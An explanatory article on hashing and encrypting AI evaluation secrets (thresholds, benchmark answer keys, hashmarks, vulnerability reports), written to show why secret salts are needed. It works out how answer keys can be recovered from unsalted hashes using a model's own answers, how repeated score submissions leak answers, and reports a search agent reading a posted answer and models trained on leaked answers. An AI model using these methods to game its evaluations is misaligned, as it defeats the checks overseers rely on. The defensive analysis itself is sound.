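*Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the password-security firm Specops measured 27.7 billion SHA-256 hashes a second on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card, but only 15.1 billion on the H200, which AI companies buy to train and run models. The H200 is slower because its designers prioritized other kinds of arithmetic. *ASUS TUF Gaming Edition RTX 4090* gives 22.1 billion for the previous generation's gaming card. One good GPU can therefore compute about 20 billion hashes a second. A large AI developer has a great many GPUs, although they may not be the best ones for hashing.

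At twenty billion guesses a second, trying all 101 whole-percentage thresholds takes about five billionths of a second. With two decimal places there are 10,001 possible values, and trying each in a thousand phrasings takes about ten million guesses, or half a millisecond.

Hashing several thresholds together helps more. Suppose a safety policy sets a whole-number percentage for each of five dangerous capabilities, and the evaluator puts all five in one file. There are about 10.5 billion combinations, which one GPU could try in half a second. With ten thresholds, one GPU would need 175 years, though ten thousand GPUs would need less than a week. An attacker would try multiples of five first, because people tend to pick them, and if all ten thresholds were multiples of five, one GPU would finish in 14 minutes.

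### One hash of a hundred answers

An answer key looks much harder to recover from its hash. Suppose a public test has 100 questions with four options each, and the evaluator publishes a single unsalted SHA-256 hash of the correct letters written in a row. There are 4^100, or 2^200, possible keys, too many for any computer to try.

An attacker doesn't need to, because the questions are public and a strong model can answer most of them. The attacker hashes the model's answers first. If the hash doesn't match, the next step is to change one answer at a time, then every pair of answers, then every set of three, until the hash matches. Each changed answer has three alternatives, so the number of keys that differ from the model's answers in exactly j places is

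C(100, j) × 3^j,

where C(100, j) is the number of ways to choose j questions out of 100. For one change this gives 300 keys and for two it gives 44,550. For five it gives about 18.3 billion. All the keys with up to five changes come to 18.6 billion, which takes one GPU about a second.

| Answers the model gets wrong | Keys to try | One GPU | 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 1.9 × 10^10 | 1 second | 0.1 milliseconds |
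| Up to 6 | 8.9 × 10^11 | 44 seconds | 4 milliseconds |
| Up to 7 | 3.6 × 10^13 | 30 minutes | 0.2 seconds |
| Up to 8 | 1.3 × 10^15 | 17 hours | 6 seconds |
| Up to 9 | 3.9 × 10^16 | 22 days | 3 minutes |
| Up to 10 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 20 months | 90 minutes |
| Up to 15 | 3.9 × 10^24 | 6 million years | 600 years |

These times are for a complete search, and on average the attacker finds the key about halfway through the last stage. They also assume efficient software. A hundred letters take up two of the 64-byte blocks in which SHA-256 processes its input, so a simple program would take twice as long as one that hashes the first 64 answers once and reuses the result while varying the other 36. Not knowing the file's format slows the search more. If the attacker has to try a thousand layouts (capital or small letters, commas or spaces), the five-error search takes 15 minutes instead of a second.

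Which row is realistic depends on the test. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. Google reported a score of 91.9% for its Gemini 3 Pro model in November 2025, or about eight errors per hundred questions, and leading models have improved since. For a hundred questions of that difficulty, an attacker should expect to need between a second and a day on one GPU. The attack is infeasible against a test on which the best models still get a third of the answers wrong.

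The time needed to recover an answer key depends more on the number of errors in a model's answers than on its percentage score. A model that scores about 92% on all 198 GPQA questions makes 16 errors, and trying every key that differs from its answers in up to 16 places would take ten thousand GPUs about a billion years. A long answer key hashed in one piece therefore resists this simple search even when models score over 90%.

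A hashed answer key may not resist an attacker who puts each question to several models many times and sees where they disagree. Suppose one model makes ten errors on a 100-question test, all among 20 questions on which the models disagree. Trying every combination of answers to those 20 takes 4^20 guesses, or about 1.1 trillion. At 20 billion guesses per second, that takes 55 seconds, compared with 20 months if the errors could be anywhere in the test. If the attacker can also narrow each doubtful question to two options, 40 of them take the same 55 seconds. Narrowing the options this way could be enough to recover the full GPQA key.

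This shortcut fails if every model confidently gets the same question wrong. Allowing for one such error among the other 80 questions multiplies the work by 241, from 55 seconds to nearly four hours. Allowing for several makes the search impractical again. Mistakes in the official key also help protect it, because the attacker has to reproduce them to get a match.

An answer key with 2^200 possible values can have very little min-entropy. If a model has a 95% chance of answering each of the 100 questions correctly, independently, it answers all of them correctly with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. For an attacker using that model, the key has 7.4 bits of min-entropy, only slightly more than a threshold equally likely to be any of 101 values. The one-second search, which covers up to five errors, succeeds 62% of the time, and the half-hour search 87%.

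A match effectively proves that the guessed key is correct, because the chance that a wrong key would produce the same 256-bit hash is negligible. It also reveals the answers that the model got wrong, which are the most useful ones to the attacker. The evaluator can't withdraw a hash that others have copied, so a key that can't be recovered with this year's models may be recoverable with next year's, which will make fewer errors.

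Tests with numerical answers can be just as vulnerable. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition that AI developers often use as a benchmark, has 15 questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. There are 10^45 possible answer keys, but if a model gets all but two of the answers right, an attacker can find the rest in about 100 million guesses. With three errors, the search takes some 23 seconds on one GPU, and with four it takes most of a day.

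#### Splitting the key into pieces

If the evaluator hashes each answer to a 100-question, four-option test separately, an attacker needs at most four guesses per question, or 400 for the whole key, and doesn't need a model.

Hashing the answer key in larger pieces doesn't help much. With ten answers per hash, each piece has about a million possibilities, and one GPU recovers the whole key in half a millisecond. With twenty answers per hash, it takes under five minutes. The attacker doesn't need to know the subject, so the attack works even on a test that every model fails. Splitting the key is safe only if each piece has its own secret salt.

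### Secret questions and confirmation attacks

When the questions are secret too, recovering them from a hash by guessing is usually impractical. Even if an attacker knew the topic and style of a 100-word question well enough to narrow each position to two possible words, there would be 2^100 versions, and ten thousand GPUs would need about 200 million years to try them. A full test set contains many such questions. Questions made from a template can be much easier to guess. If an evaluator takes a public arithmetic problem, changes one number to another below 1,000 and hashes the new question separately, an attacker needs at most a thousand guesses.

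An outsider who can't reconstruct a test set from its hash can still recognise a copy through a confirmation attack, which means hashing the copy and checking for a match. Hashed personal data can be identified in a similar way. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp, an online counselling service, gave Facebook the hashed email addresses of people who had visited or used it, knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing. Facebook could do so by hashing its own users' addresses and looking for matches. Reardon, Egelman and colleagues (2026), in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, identified people in datasets of hashed email addresses and device identifiers, and then emailed some of them a survey.

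Confirmation can be useful when a test set leaks. A journalist who receives a file that supposedly contains a secret benchmark can hash it to check whether it is genuine, without trusting the evaluator. A developer that wants to keep the benchmark out of its training data can hash its documents and discard any that match. This filter is fragile because an extra space or a different file format changes the hash. It also misses a web page that quotes only three of the questions. Publishing a hash for each question would catch more copies, but it would also make guesses at individual questions easier to confirm.

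The same check helps people cheat. Someone selling a stolen test set can prove to buyers that it is the real, final version. A developer that logged the questions during a test run can confirm that it has the complete set, in the right order and final wording. The evaluator doesn't need the public hash to check a suspected leak, because it can compare the leak with the original file.

A partial leak does more damage. If the hash covers one file containing both questions and answers, the questions protect the answers only while they stay secret, and the developer may already have them from the test run. If it can also work out the file's layout, it has only the answers left to guess, as in the 100-question example. The developer has the most to gain from cheating, and the hash of a secret test set may therefore protect the answers from it no better than the hash of an answer key to public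 questions would.

Redaction creates a similar problem. An evaluator might publish the unsalted hash of a 40-page testing plan and later release the plan as plain text with the threshold blacked out. An outsider can try each whole percentage from 0 to 100 in the gap, hash each version and see which one matches. Even with 40 pages to hash each time, a laptop would finish in less than a second.

A secret salt prevents all of these attacks, and the evaluator can still check a suspected leak. It can compare the file and announce the result, or give the salt in confidence to an investigator who makes the comparison. The evaluator decides whether and when anyone gets confirmation.

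### How long the salt has to be

With a k-bit secret salt, an attacker must search up to 101 × 2^k combinations of threshold and salt to find a whole-percentage threshold. The chance of guessing the salt in q tries is q/2^k, so the time depends almost entirely on k. The table shows how long a complete search would take. On average, an attacker would need half that time. Testing a single suspected value would take about a hundredth of the full time.

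The last column uses the guessing rate of the Bitcoin network, whose computers together make roughly 10^21 attempts a second to find hashes with a rare property. Each attempt takes two rounds of SHA-256, and the table counts it as one guess. Matching that rate would take about 100 billion good GPUs. Bitcoin's machines are no threat to a salted threshold, because their chips are built to hash Bitcoin's own data and little else. The column shows how fast an attacker could guess with specialised hardware on the largest scale yet built.

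| Secret salt | One GPU (2 × 10^10 per second) | 10,000 GPUs (2 × 10^14 per second) | Bitcoin network's rate (10^21 per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 22 seconds | 2 milliseconds | under a nanosecond |
| 64 bits | 3,000 years | 108 days | 2 seconds |
| 80 bits | 190 million years | 19,000 years | 34 hours |
| 128 bits | 5 × 10^22 years | 5 × 10^18 years | 1.1 × 10^12 years |
| 256 bits | 2 × 10^61 years | 2 × 10^57 years | 4 × 10^50 years |

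The .eu domain's salt in the 2014 survey was "5ca1ab1e", which is eight hexadecimal characters, or 32 bits. It looks random but reads as "scalable". Even a random salt of that length, kept secret, would delay one GPU by only 22 seconds.

A 64-bit salt protects the threshold from a hobbyist but not from a company that can use ten thousand GPUs for a few months. Since a developer may have far more GPUs than that, and may care a great deal about the threshold, 64 bits is too short. An 80-bit salt would withstand any GPU cluster of that size, but specialised chips working at the Bitcoin network's rate would find it in a day and a half.

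A search for a 128-bit salt at Bitcoin's hash rate would take about a trillion years, yet the salt is only 32 hexadecimal characters long.

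## Hashed answer keys that anyone can check

Until the evaluator reveals a secret salt, nobody else can check answers against the hashes, so a developer who wants to score its own model has to send the model or its answers to the evaluator and wait. Posting the answers would let developers do the scoring themselves, but models now find posted answers. *Glasseek* (2026) describes a search agent that opened a paper discussing its test question and read that the correct answer was "Copper". Answers also end up in training data, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that this problem got sharply worse within a month.

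*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed a compromise in which the evaluator publishes the questions and a hash of each answer, so that anyone can score a model without seeing the answer key. It was intended for dangerous subjects such as bioterrorism and cyberwarfare, where an ordinary benchmark with published answers would amount to a public FAQ.

### How a hashmark works

Several experts each write questions and answers in their field. They hash every answer with a deliberately slow hash function, using the question as the salt, so the answer a to question q becomes H(q, a). They send the questions and the hashes to an auditor and keep the answers to themselves.

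The auditor passes each expert's questions, without the hashes, to all the other experts. They answer the ones they can, leave the rest blank, and hash their answers in the same way. The auditor throws out any question that too few experts answered or on which the hashes disagree, and publishes what is left. To score a model, a developer runs it on the questions, hashes each answer together with its question, and counts the matches.

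Comparing hashes lets the auditor remove bad questions without reading any answers. This works only because the same answer to the same question always produces the same hash. The salt in a hashmark has to be public, because if each expert added a secret random salt, identical answers would have different hashes and neither the auditor nor the developer could compare them.

As in password storage, a public salt only stops an attacker from reusing hashes. Someone with a list of 1,000 chemical names has to hash the list again for each question, but needs at most 1,000 hashes to find any answer on it. The auditor can run the same search, so the answers are secret from the auditor only if they are hard to guess.

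Bricman concedes that an attacker can quickly find the answer to a yes-or-no question by hashing both options, and asks experts for answers that are "obscure, yet unambiguous". The answers must be unambiguous because changing one character changes the whole hash. One suggestion is to ask for a chemical's standard name. But both conditions are hard to satisfy together, because answers with one agreed spelling often appear on a standard list, which an attacker can download.

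The other weakness the paper concedes has become more serious since publication. A language model that rarely gives the right answer on its first try may give it within its first hundred, and an attacker can hash all hundred. Bricman calls this likelihood prioritization and says that only slow hashing and the salt hinder it. The salt doesn't hinder an attack on a single question, so slow hashing is the only defense in that case.

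### Why no salt can hide a short list

The weakness does not come from a poor choice of salt or hash function. Suppose that outsiders can check a guess on their own computers, without any secret, and that each check takes time t. An attacker ranks the possible answers from most to least likely, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and checks them in that order. After G checks the attacker has found the answer with probability

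p₁ + p₂ + ... + p_G,

and has spent at most G × t. The salt doesn't appear in either expression. Canetti's hash, which also lets anyone check a guess, has the same limit.

Cloud storage has the same problem. Companies save space by keeping only one copy of a file that many customers upload. This works with encryption only if identical files still match once encrypted, so the software derives the encryption key from a hash of the file and a public random string. Bellare, Keelveedhi and Ristenpart (2013), in *DupLESS*, call this method "inherently subject to brute-force attacks" when the file comes from a known set. An attacker can encrypt each candidate and look for a match, and the random string, effectively a 128-bit public salt, does not prevent this.

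A commitment H(r, q, a) with a secret salt r prevents the attack because nobody can test a guess until the evaluator reveals r. But it also prevents a developer from confirming a model's correct answer before then. An evaluator therefore cannot both hide a four-option answer and let strangers check it offline.

Language-model agents can already do the guessing themselves. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (Wu, Wen et al., 2026) turned it into a benchmark. One task gives the MD5 hash of the name of one of Google's models on Hugging Face and asks which model it is. The agent has to list the models and hash each name. Within four attempts, GPT-5 solved 47.5% of the medium tasks, which draw the answer from seven separate searches, and 20.0% of the hardest tasks. Agents mostly failed because they had not collected all the candidates. The benchmark let each agent run code only once, since otherwise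 it could have kept guessing until something matched. An attacker would have no such limit, and newer models are better at searching.

Short free-text answers can be guessed too, even without a list. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) considers someone trying to recover a language model's output from its hashes. Only a few words are likely to follow any given word, so one specialised hashing chip could recover any meaningful sequence of up to six tokens (words or parts of words) in under a month.

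Bricman replies that a hashmark only has to make the attack require enough resources to be unattractive. He also argues that a model which finds the answer in a hundred tries already had the knowledge to some extent, so little new has leaked. This second reply is weak for dangerous subjects, because a list of a hundred possible answers is much less useful than the right one. Without the published hash, someone might need laboratory work to identify the correct answer.

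### What a slow hash buys

The first reply holds only if each guess takes a lot of computation. Bricman suggests Argon2id, a password-hashing function, set to make 128 passes over 100 MiB of memory. At that setting, one core of an ordinary processor computes about one hash a minute, while a good GPU computes over a trillion SHA-256 hashes in the same time. The table applies the Argon2id rate to a test of 1,000 questions and assumes that a rented core costs five cents an hour.

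| Answers hashed per question | One question, one core | 1,000 questions | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (an honest test) | 1 minute | 17 core-hours | $0.83 |
| 4 (every option) | 4 minutes | 67 core-hours | $3.33 |
| 100 (a model's top guesses) | 1 hour 40 minutes | 1,667 core-hours | $83 |
| 1,000 (a list of names) | 16 hours 40 minutes | 16,667 core-hours | $833 |

Even the longest search costs less than a thousand dollars, and an attacker with a thousand cores would finish it overnight. The rate of one hash a minute may also overstate the strength of the defence. A well-optimised program should run several times faster on a current processor, and a graphics card with 32 GB of memory has room for about 300 of these computations at once.

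Making the hash even slower would slow honest users by the same factor. An attacker always needs the computing time of one honest test multiplied by the number of candidates to try, which is at most four for a four-option question. A developer that scores 50 versions of a model during training needs 833 core-hours, more than twelve times the amount needed to extract the whole four-option key. For a search through 1,000 names to cost a million dollars per question, each hash would have to cost $1,000, and one honest run through the test would also cost a million dollars.

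The evaluator can avoid this work. *Might I Get Pwned* (2021), a design for a service that tells people whether their password has leaked, includes a puzzle that takes the user 100 milliseconds to solve but the server only about half a millisecond to set, because the server has a mathematical shortcut. In another version, the server hashes in a short random string and throws it away, so whoever checks a guess has to try all the possible strings. The string is in effect a secret salt short enough to find. With a 40-bit salt and SHA-256, a GPU would need about a minute to rule out each wrong guess. Honest users still have to do as much work per guess as attackers.

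Hashing answers in groups makes a much bigger difference. Bricman mentions dividing a test into stages, where joining the answers to one stage gives the key that decrypts the next. Twenty four-option questions have about a trillion possible sets of answers, which would take one core two million years to try at a minute each. However, a developer whose model got nineteen right would learn only that at least one answer was wrong. It could then try the 60 sets that differ from its model's answers in one place, which takes an hour, so grouping protects the answers only when the model makes several mistakes.

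### Checking through a server

A slow hash raises t, the time per check. The evaluator can instead cap G, the number of checks, but this requires a secret that outsiders lack. The simplest arrangement is a server that holds the key and returns scores. *TRUCE* (2024) explored ways to test models on benchmarks that stay private. *QuArch* (2025), a test of computer architecture knowledge, withholds some of its questions and requires developers to submit their models for evaluation on them.

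An ordinary scoring server receives the model's answers, but a developer may not want to send out what its model wrote about bioweapons. An oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF) lets the developer check an answer without revealing it. *RFC 9497*, by Davidson, Faz-Hernandez and colleagues, specifies OPRFs in detail. The evaluator's server holds a secret key k. The developer converts an answer into a point P on an elliptic curve, multiplies it by a random number r and sends the result, rP. The server multiplies that by k and sends back krP. The developer divides out r, which leaves kP, and hashes it to get the final value. If the evaluator has published the corresponding value for the correct answer, the developer can check whether the two match.

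The random r hides the answer from the server completely, and the developer doesn't learn k. Nobody can test a guess offline, so k acts as a secret salt, but people can still ask the server for a limited number of checks. In one variant of the protocol, both sides also enter a piece of public information. If an evaluator used the question number, the server could count guesses per question without seeing them. The protocol can also include a proof that the server used the same key as for everyone else. Without this proof, a dishonest evaluator could make one developer's correct answers fail.

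The published values can also serve as commitments. If the evaluator fixes the public counterpart of k at the start and later releases k with the answers, anyone can recompute the values and check that the answers did not change.

The cap works better when the list of possible answers is longer. Five guesses per question give an attacker only a 0.5% chance of finding one of 1,000 equally likely names, but they always reveal the answer to a four-option question, since three wrong guesses leave only one option. An attacker with several accounts also gets more guesses. The evaluator could make everyone share one limit per question, much as *SafeKeeper* (2017) limits password guesses by the salt attached to each account, but then one attacker could use up the guesses and lock out honest developers. *DupLESS* makes users log in and bases the limit on normal use. If no customer writes more than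 two million files a week, the key server answers no more than two million requests a week, or about three a second. That rate severely limits an attacker guessing the contents of files, but it is too high to protect a multiple-choice test.

If an attacker steals k, they can again try to guess all the answers offline. SecureDNA, a system launched in late 2022 that checks orders for synthetic DNA against a secret database of hazards, reduces this risk by splitting the key among several servers (*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, 2024). It is probably the closest thing in use to a secret answer key that strangers can query. In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025), Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues found that the servers never verified who was connecting to them. If a DNA manufacturer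 connected to a corrupted server, an attacker could use this flaw to get around the rate limits that keep the database secret. SecureDNA adopted the fix they recommended.

Returning only the total score doesn't solve the problem either. As Bricman points out, an attacker can change one answer, resubmit and see whether the total changes. A four-option question takes at most two changes, because a rise or fall in the total identifies the correct answer, and if neither change has an effect, the fourth option must be correct. An attacker can therefore recover the answers to a hundred such questions in at most 201 submissions, including the first.

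A developer that does its own scoring can also lie about the result, whether it uses a hashmark or an oblivious server. Bricman hoped that zero-knowledge proofs, which show, without revealing private inputs, that someone ran a computation correctly, would one day prevent this. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) presented such proofs for model scores and suggested identifying a private benchmark by its hash.

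### Published answers that are deliberately uncertain

Another approach lets anyone check answers offline but makes a match only weak evidence that an answer is right. *Overcoming Copyright Barriers in Corpus Distribution Through Non-Reversible Hashing* (2026) does this for datasets built on copyrighted books. It hashes each word and cuts the hash so short that many words share it, which leaves an attacker with a set of possible words instead of one. If an evaluator cut the hash of each answer to a single bit, an attacker with 1,000 candidate answers to a question would still have about 500 left. But about half of all wrong answers would count as right, so a model that answered 60% of the questions correctly would score about 80%.

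*CapBencher* (Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes adding randomness to the benchmark questions themselves. If the answer to a maths problem is 42, the modified problem asks the model to work out the answer and then add or subtract 1 at random, so both 41 and 43 are correct. The benchmark's creator picks one of them at random, say 43, and publishes it as the answer. For multiple-choice questions, the creator treats the options as a circle and publishes one of the two neighbours of the right option.

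Someone who sees 43 knows that the original answer was 42 or 44. The creator was equally likely to publish 43 in either case, so an attacker who guesses 42 cannot use the published answer to confirm it. The method therefore avoids the limit on hashmarks. However, it hides only one bit per question, and a good model can often tell which of two answers is right. Ishida and colleagues gave models the published answer and the rule and asked for the original, but this information did not help in most cases. The method is still unsuitable for a key to bioterrorism questions, because narrowing an answer to two possibilities would reveal most of it.

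The randomized answer key is mainly meant to detect cheating. Each question has L acceptable answers, and the published one is drawn at random. Ability alone therefore earns a score of at most 1/L on average, which is a cap of 50% when each question has two acceptable answers. A model that scores significantly above the cap has probably seen the published answers. On a test of 1,000 questions with a 50% cap, a score of 527 or more would occur by luck less than 5% of the time.

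Ishida and colleagues checked this by training Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models on the published answers of various benchmarks. The models' scores rose past the cap and stayed there, and larger models crossed it after fewer passes through the data. Training on English versions also raised scores in several other languages, and the test detected some of these cases. In another experiment, they gave an automated search only the total score on a version of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with a cap of 50%. After many queries, the search merged three models that had each scored between 39.9% and 41.0% into one that scored 56.5%. The total score had leaked enough information for the search to fit the random draws, much as one would expect from Bricman's argument about changing one answer at a time.

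The added randomness makes the test less precise. One can estimate a model's accuracy on the original questions from its capped score, but on GSM8K the standard deviation of the estimate rises from about 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points. Restoring the original precision would take roughly six times as many questions.

The alarm also misses much cheating. A model that can honestly solve 60% of the problems scores about 30% on the capped version, and it would have to memorise more than a quarter of the published answers to reach 50%. Ishida and colleagues propose an additional check for such cases that requires a trusted evaluator with access to the original answers. A developer that worked out the original answers and trained on those would not set off the alarm, because its model would match only about half of the published ones.

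## Hashes and encrypted answers that AI groups have published

Most evaluators don't need outsiders to check guesses before the reveal, so an ordinary commitment is enough. In 2026, three groups published commitments. The small project PRML hashes pass marks, the AI company Anthropic hashed reports of unpatched security flaws, and a group of mathematicians encrypted the answers to ten research questions. In each case, something other than a dedicated salt has to stop outsiders from guessing the content.

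### A pass mark in a 316-byte file

PRML, the format whose author was seeking money on Manifund, has the evaluator write a short file called a manifest before a test. The manifest has nine required fields: the format version, an identifier for the claim, the time of creation, the metric, a comparator such as "at least", the threshold, the dataset's name and hash, a random seed, and the producer's name. A program called falsify converts the manifest to a standard sequence of bytes and computes its SHA-256 hash. In the project's demonstration, someone locks a 316-byte manifest and then lowers the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80. The hash no longer matches, and the program prints "TAMPERED".

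By default, the program's publishing command posts the whole manifest to a public registry, along with a signed timestamp and an entry in a public log, so no information is hidden behind the hash. A sealed mode publishes only the hash and the timestamps, which suits an evaluator who wants to keep the threshold secret until the results are in.

The standard byte sequence lets versions of the program in four programming languages compute the same hash. It also helps an attacker, who no longer has to try different spacings and spellings. The threshold stays hidden only if some other field is unpredictable, and most are easy to guess. The metric is often accuracy, there are only a few comparators, and people tend to choose 42 as a seed. The timestamp also shows the latest time the evaluator could have created the file.

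The example in the documentation for *falsify-js*, the JavaScript version, would hide nothing. Its claim identifier is 01900000-0000-7000-8000-000000000000, a constant that also appears in other examples. Its dataset hash is the SHA-256 hash of an empty file, which many programmers would recognise. If an evaluator copied that identifier into a sealed manifest for a test on a public dataset, an outsider might try every combination of 20 metrics, 4 comparators, 101 thresholds, 10 datasets, 10 seeds and every second of the day on which the evaluator published the hash, or about 70 billion manifests. Each guess takes about six times as long as hashing a short line, because a 316-byte manifest fills six of SHA-256's blocks, but one good GPU would still finish in about 20 seconds.

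The program's setup command avoids this problem by writing a new identifier into each manifest. The identifier is a UUIDv7, a standard 128-bit label in which 48 bits record the time in milliseconds, 6 bits are fixed and up to 74 are random. If the identifier stays private, it works as a secret salt. Even if an outsider knew the exact millisecond, trying 101 thresholds with every value of 74 random bits would take ten thousand GPUs at least 300 years, though hardware working at the Bitcoin network's rate would need only about half an hour. An outsider who knew only the minute would have to try 60,000 possible times, which would stretch that half hour to more than three years. This is ample protection for a threshold that will be public in a few months, but a purpose-made salt would normally have 128 random bits.

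The identifier may not stay private, because someone could reasonably use it to refer to a claim in a file name, an email or a progress report. It also reveals the time of creation to the millisecond, so an outsider who sees it may have little left to guess except the threshold. The project's plugin for MLflow, a program for tracking machine-learning experiments, also copies the threshold into the record of each run, where anyone with access to the records can read it.

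A private dataset also offers some protection, because its hash is one of the hashed fields and an outsider can't compute it without the exact file. But the evaluator has to keep this hash secret, and may already have published it as a commitment to the test set. If the evaluator posts the plain dataset hash alongside a sealed PRML manifest, only the identifiers still protect the manifest. The same happens when several manifests use the same dataset, because opening one reveals the dataset hash in all the others.

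None of the nine required fields is a salt, and falsify's package page has no instruction for users of sealed mode to generate a fresh identifier or keep it secret. An early version of falsify's *Security policy* lists three problems to report privately: two different specifications that produce the same hash, a contradictory claim that passes the program's checks, and a way to run unauthorised code. Recovering a hidden threshold is not on that list, though the policy may be older than sealed mode. The setup command generates a fresh identifier, so the danger is mainly to people who copy an example or reuse an old manifest as a template. A cautious evaluator could add 128 random bits to the dataset's name, which appears to be free text.

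The project has reported results against registered criteria. On 11 October 2026 it hashed and timestamped six pass marks for a test of SynthID-Text, a watermark for AI-written text. The results met the criteria for 8 of 12 outcomes. Earlier that year it had publicly predicted that at least three outside contributors would join within 14 days, and none did. It's encouraging that the project published its failures, but its page doesn't describe either case as sealed, so they are weak evidence of how well the hiding works. PRML has only one maintainer, and nobody outside the project has yet written an independent version of the program.

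### Fifteen hashes of security flaws

Anthropic's commitments cover much longer documents. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of them, so describing the rest would have helped attackers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists 15 hashes, seven of written reports and eight of proofs of concept (code that demonstrates a flaw). The hashes use the 224-bit version of SHA-3, a newer family of standard hash functions than SHA-256's.

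The post explains that the scheme relies on preimage resistance (essentially one-wayness), which protects only content that is hard to guess. It describes each value as the hash of a particular document and doesn't mention a salt. The documents are probably hard enough to guess without one. Someone might guess which program has a flaw, and perhaps what kind, but wouldn't reproduce several pages of prose or working code exactly. A confirmation attack on a leaked report would still work, because anyone with a copy could hash it and compare the result with the published value.

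According to a footnote to the post, a commitment proves nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty". But outsiders can rule out empty files because the hashes have no salt. The 224-bit SHA-3 hash of an empty file begins with 6b4e0342, and none of the 15 hashes begins that way.

Carlini and colleagues add that they could not later reveal a different document with the same hash, "for similar reasons". That claim instead depends on collision resistance, because a dishonest author could prepare both documents in advance. Finding a collision in a 224-bit hash would take about 2^112 attempts, fewer than for SHA-256 but still far more than anyone could make.

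In the post, Anthropic promises to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting the flaw to the affected party. For a flaw reported on the day of the post, the deadline was 20 August. In July, none of the 15 hashes had been replaced. The post doesn't give the report dates, so readers can't work out exactly when each document is due.

### A ledger of 7,349 hashes

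Anthropic later applied the idea on a much larger scale. In a message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) quoted the new dashboard's count of 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects on 22 May. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects. Anthropic counts a vulnerability as disclosed once it has told the software's maintainers, which may be months before it tells the public. The dashboard's ledger then held 7,349 hashes, more than the number of disclosed vulnerabilities, because it also includes findings that Anthropic has yet to report and some that it has withdrawn.

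Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to compute an entry. The company puts the details of a finding into a standard JSON file, a common text format for structured data, with the fields in sorted order and no spaces between them. It then hashes the file with the 512-bit version of SHA-3. The fields include:

- the finding's identifier, project, title and bug class
- the version of the code and the location of the flaw
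- the times at which the finding was discovered and the record created
- severity ratings from Claude and from an outside security firm
- a description, technical details and steps to reproduce the flaw
- the SHA-256 hash of the proof of concept

There is no salt on the list. As a finding moves through the process, the ledger shows more of it.

| Status of the finding | What the public can see |
|---|---|
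| Not yet reported to the maintainer | Hash and commitment date |
| Reported | Also the status, severity ratings and discovery date |
| Disclosure window closed | Also the identifier, project and bug class, with a page that normally includes the full JSON file |
| Withdrawn before publication | Hash and commitment date, struck through and marked "withdrawn" |
| Withdrawn after publication | Identifier and advisories, with the date of withdrawal and the reason |
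| Found to duplicate another Anthropic finding before publication | Hash and commitment date, marked "duplicate" |

An attacker can't feasibly guess a complete record, because the description and the steps to reproduce the flaw are free text, and the hash of the proof of concept acts as a salt while the code is private, much like the dataset hash in PRML. But when Anthropic computes the hash, it writes "null" in any field that it doesn't know or doesn't commit, so a record could have very little free text. Some published titles contain only a bug type, a file name and a line number, and an attacker could generate millions of these from a project's public code. The severity ratings and discovery date that the ledger shows early are also hashed fields, so the attacker has less to guess.

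In a record like that, most of the protection would come from the identifier and the exact times. The identifiers end in eight letters and digits, which appear to be random and drawn from a set of 32 characters. If so, they add 40 bits, which one GPU could search in a few minutes if the attacker knew everything else. The time fields would lengthen the search by an amount that depends on how precisely Anthropic records them. An attack is less attractive because outsiders can't tell from the hashes which records are this bare. Adding a field with 32 random bytes would remove the problem without changing how anyone verifying a published record recomputes its hash.

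Anthropic never removes a hash from the ledger. Without this rule, it could publish many hashes and quietly delete those that turned out to be mistakes. An evaluator could cheat similarly by committing to ten thresholds and opening only the convenient one. A permanent list at least lets outsiders count the commitments that the author never opened. But an entry withdrawn before publication shows only a hash and a date, so readers can't judge whether Anthropic had a good reason to withdraw it. The reason may be innocent, such as a flaw that was already known or an edit to the details that produced a new hash and therefore a new entry. In the November update, the total number of findings reported to maintainers fell because many had turned out to duplicate other Anthropic findings.

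Anthropic takes the "date committed" in the ledger from its own records and warns that it can be earlier than the date on which it computed the hash or first listed it. Outsiders therefore still need a dated copy of the ledger made by somebody else to check the timing.

Anthropic has begun to open these commitments. On 2 November the dashboard listed fewer than 100 of the 230 entries assigned to its findings in CVE, the standard public catalogue of software flaws. The rest either belonged to findings still within their disclosure window or had not yet been published in the catalogue. When 168 findings were about to reach the 90-day deadline, the security company VulnCheck called the ledger "a meaningful first step" and argued that Anthropic's conduct over the following month would show whether the ledger was a genuine commitment.

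### Encrypted answers to ten mathematics questions

*First Proof* tests whether AI systems can solve research problems in mathematics. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions that they had solved in their own work but whose answers they had not posted online. They put encrypted solutions on the project's website, invited anyone to try the questions with any AI system, and released the solutions about a week later, on 13 February.

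Eight of the ten questions ask whether a statement is true or whether something exists, so an unsalted hash of a bare "yes" or "no" would have revealed the answer. Encryption under a random key prevents this because an attacker would need the key to test whether a file contains "yes". The key therefore serves the same purpose as a secret salt. Unlike a hash, an encrypted file is usually about as long as the original, so its length could reveal whether the answer is "yes" or "no" unless the author padded both to the same size.

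First Proof encrypted complete proofs of up to about five pages, which even a plain hash would have hidden. But an author who publishes a hash has to keep the document safe and publish it later, whereas an encrypted document is already public in encrypted form and the author only has to release a short key. The author could also give a copy of the key to a trusted outsider, who could open the file if the author failed to release the key.

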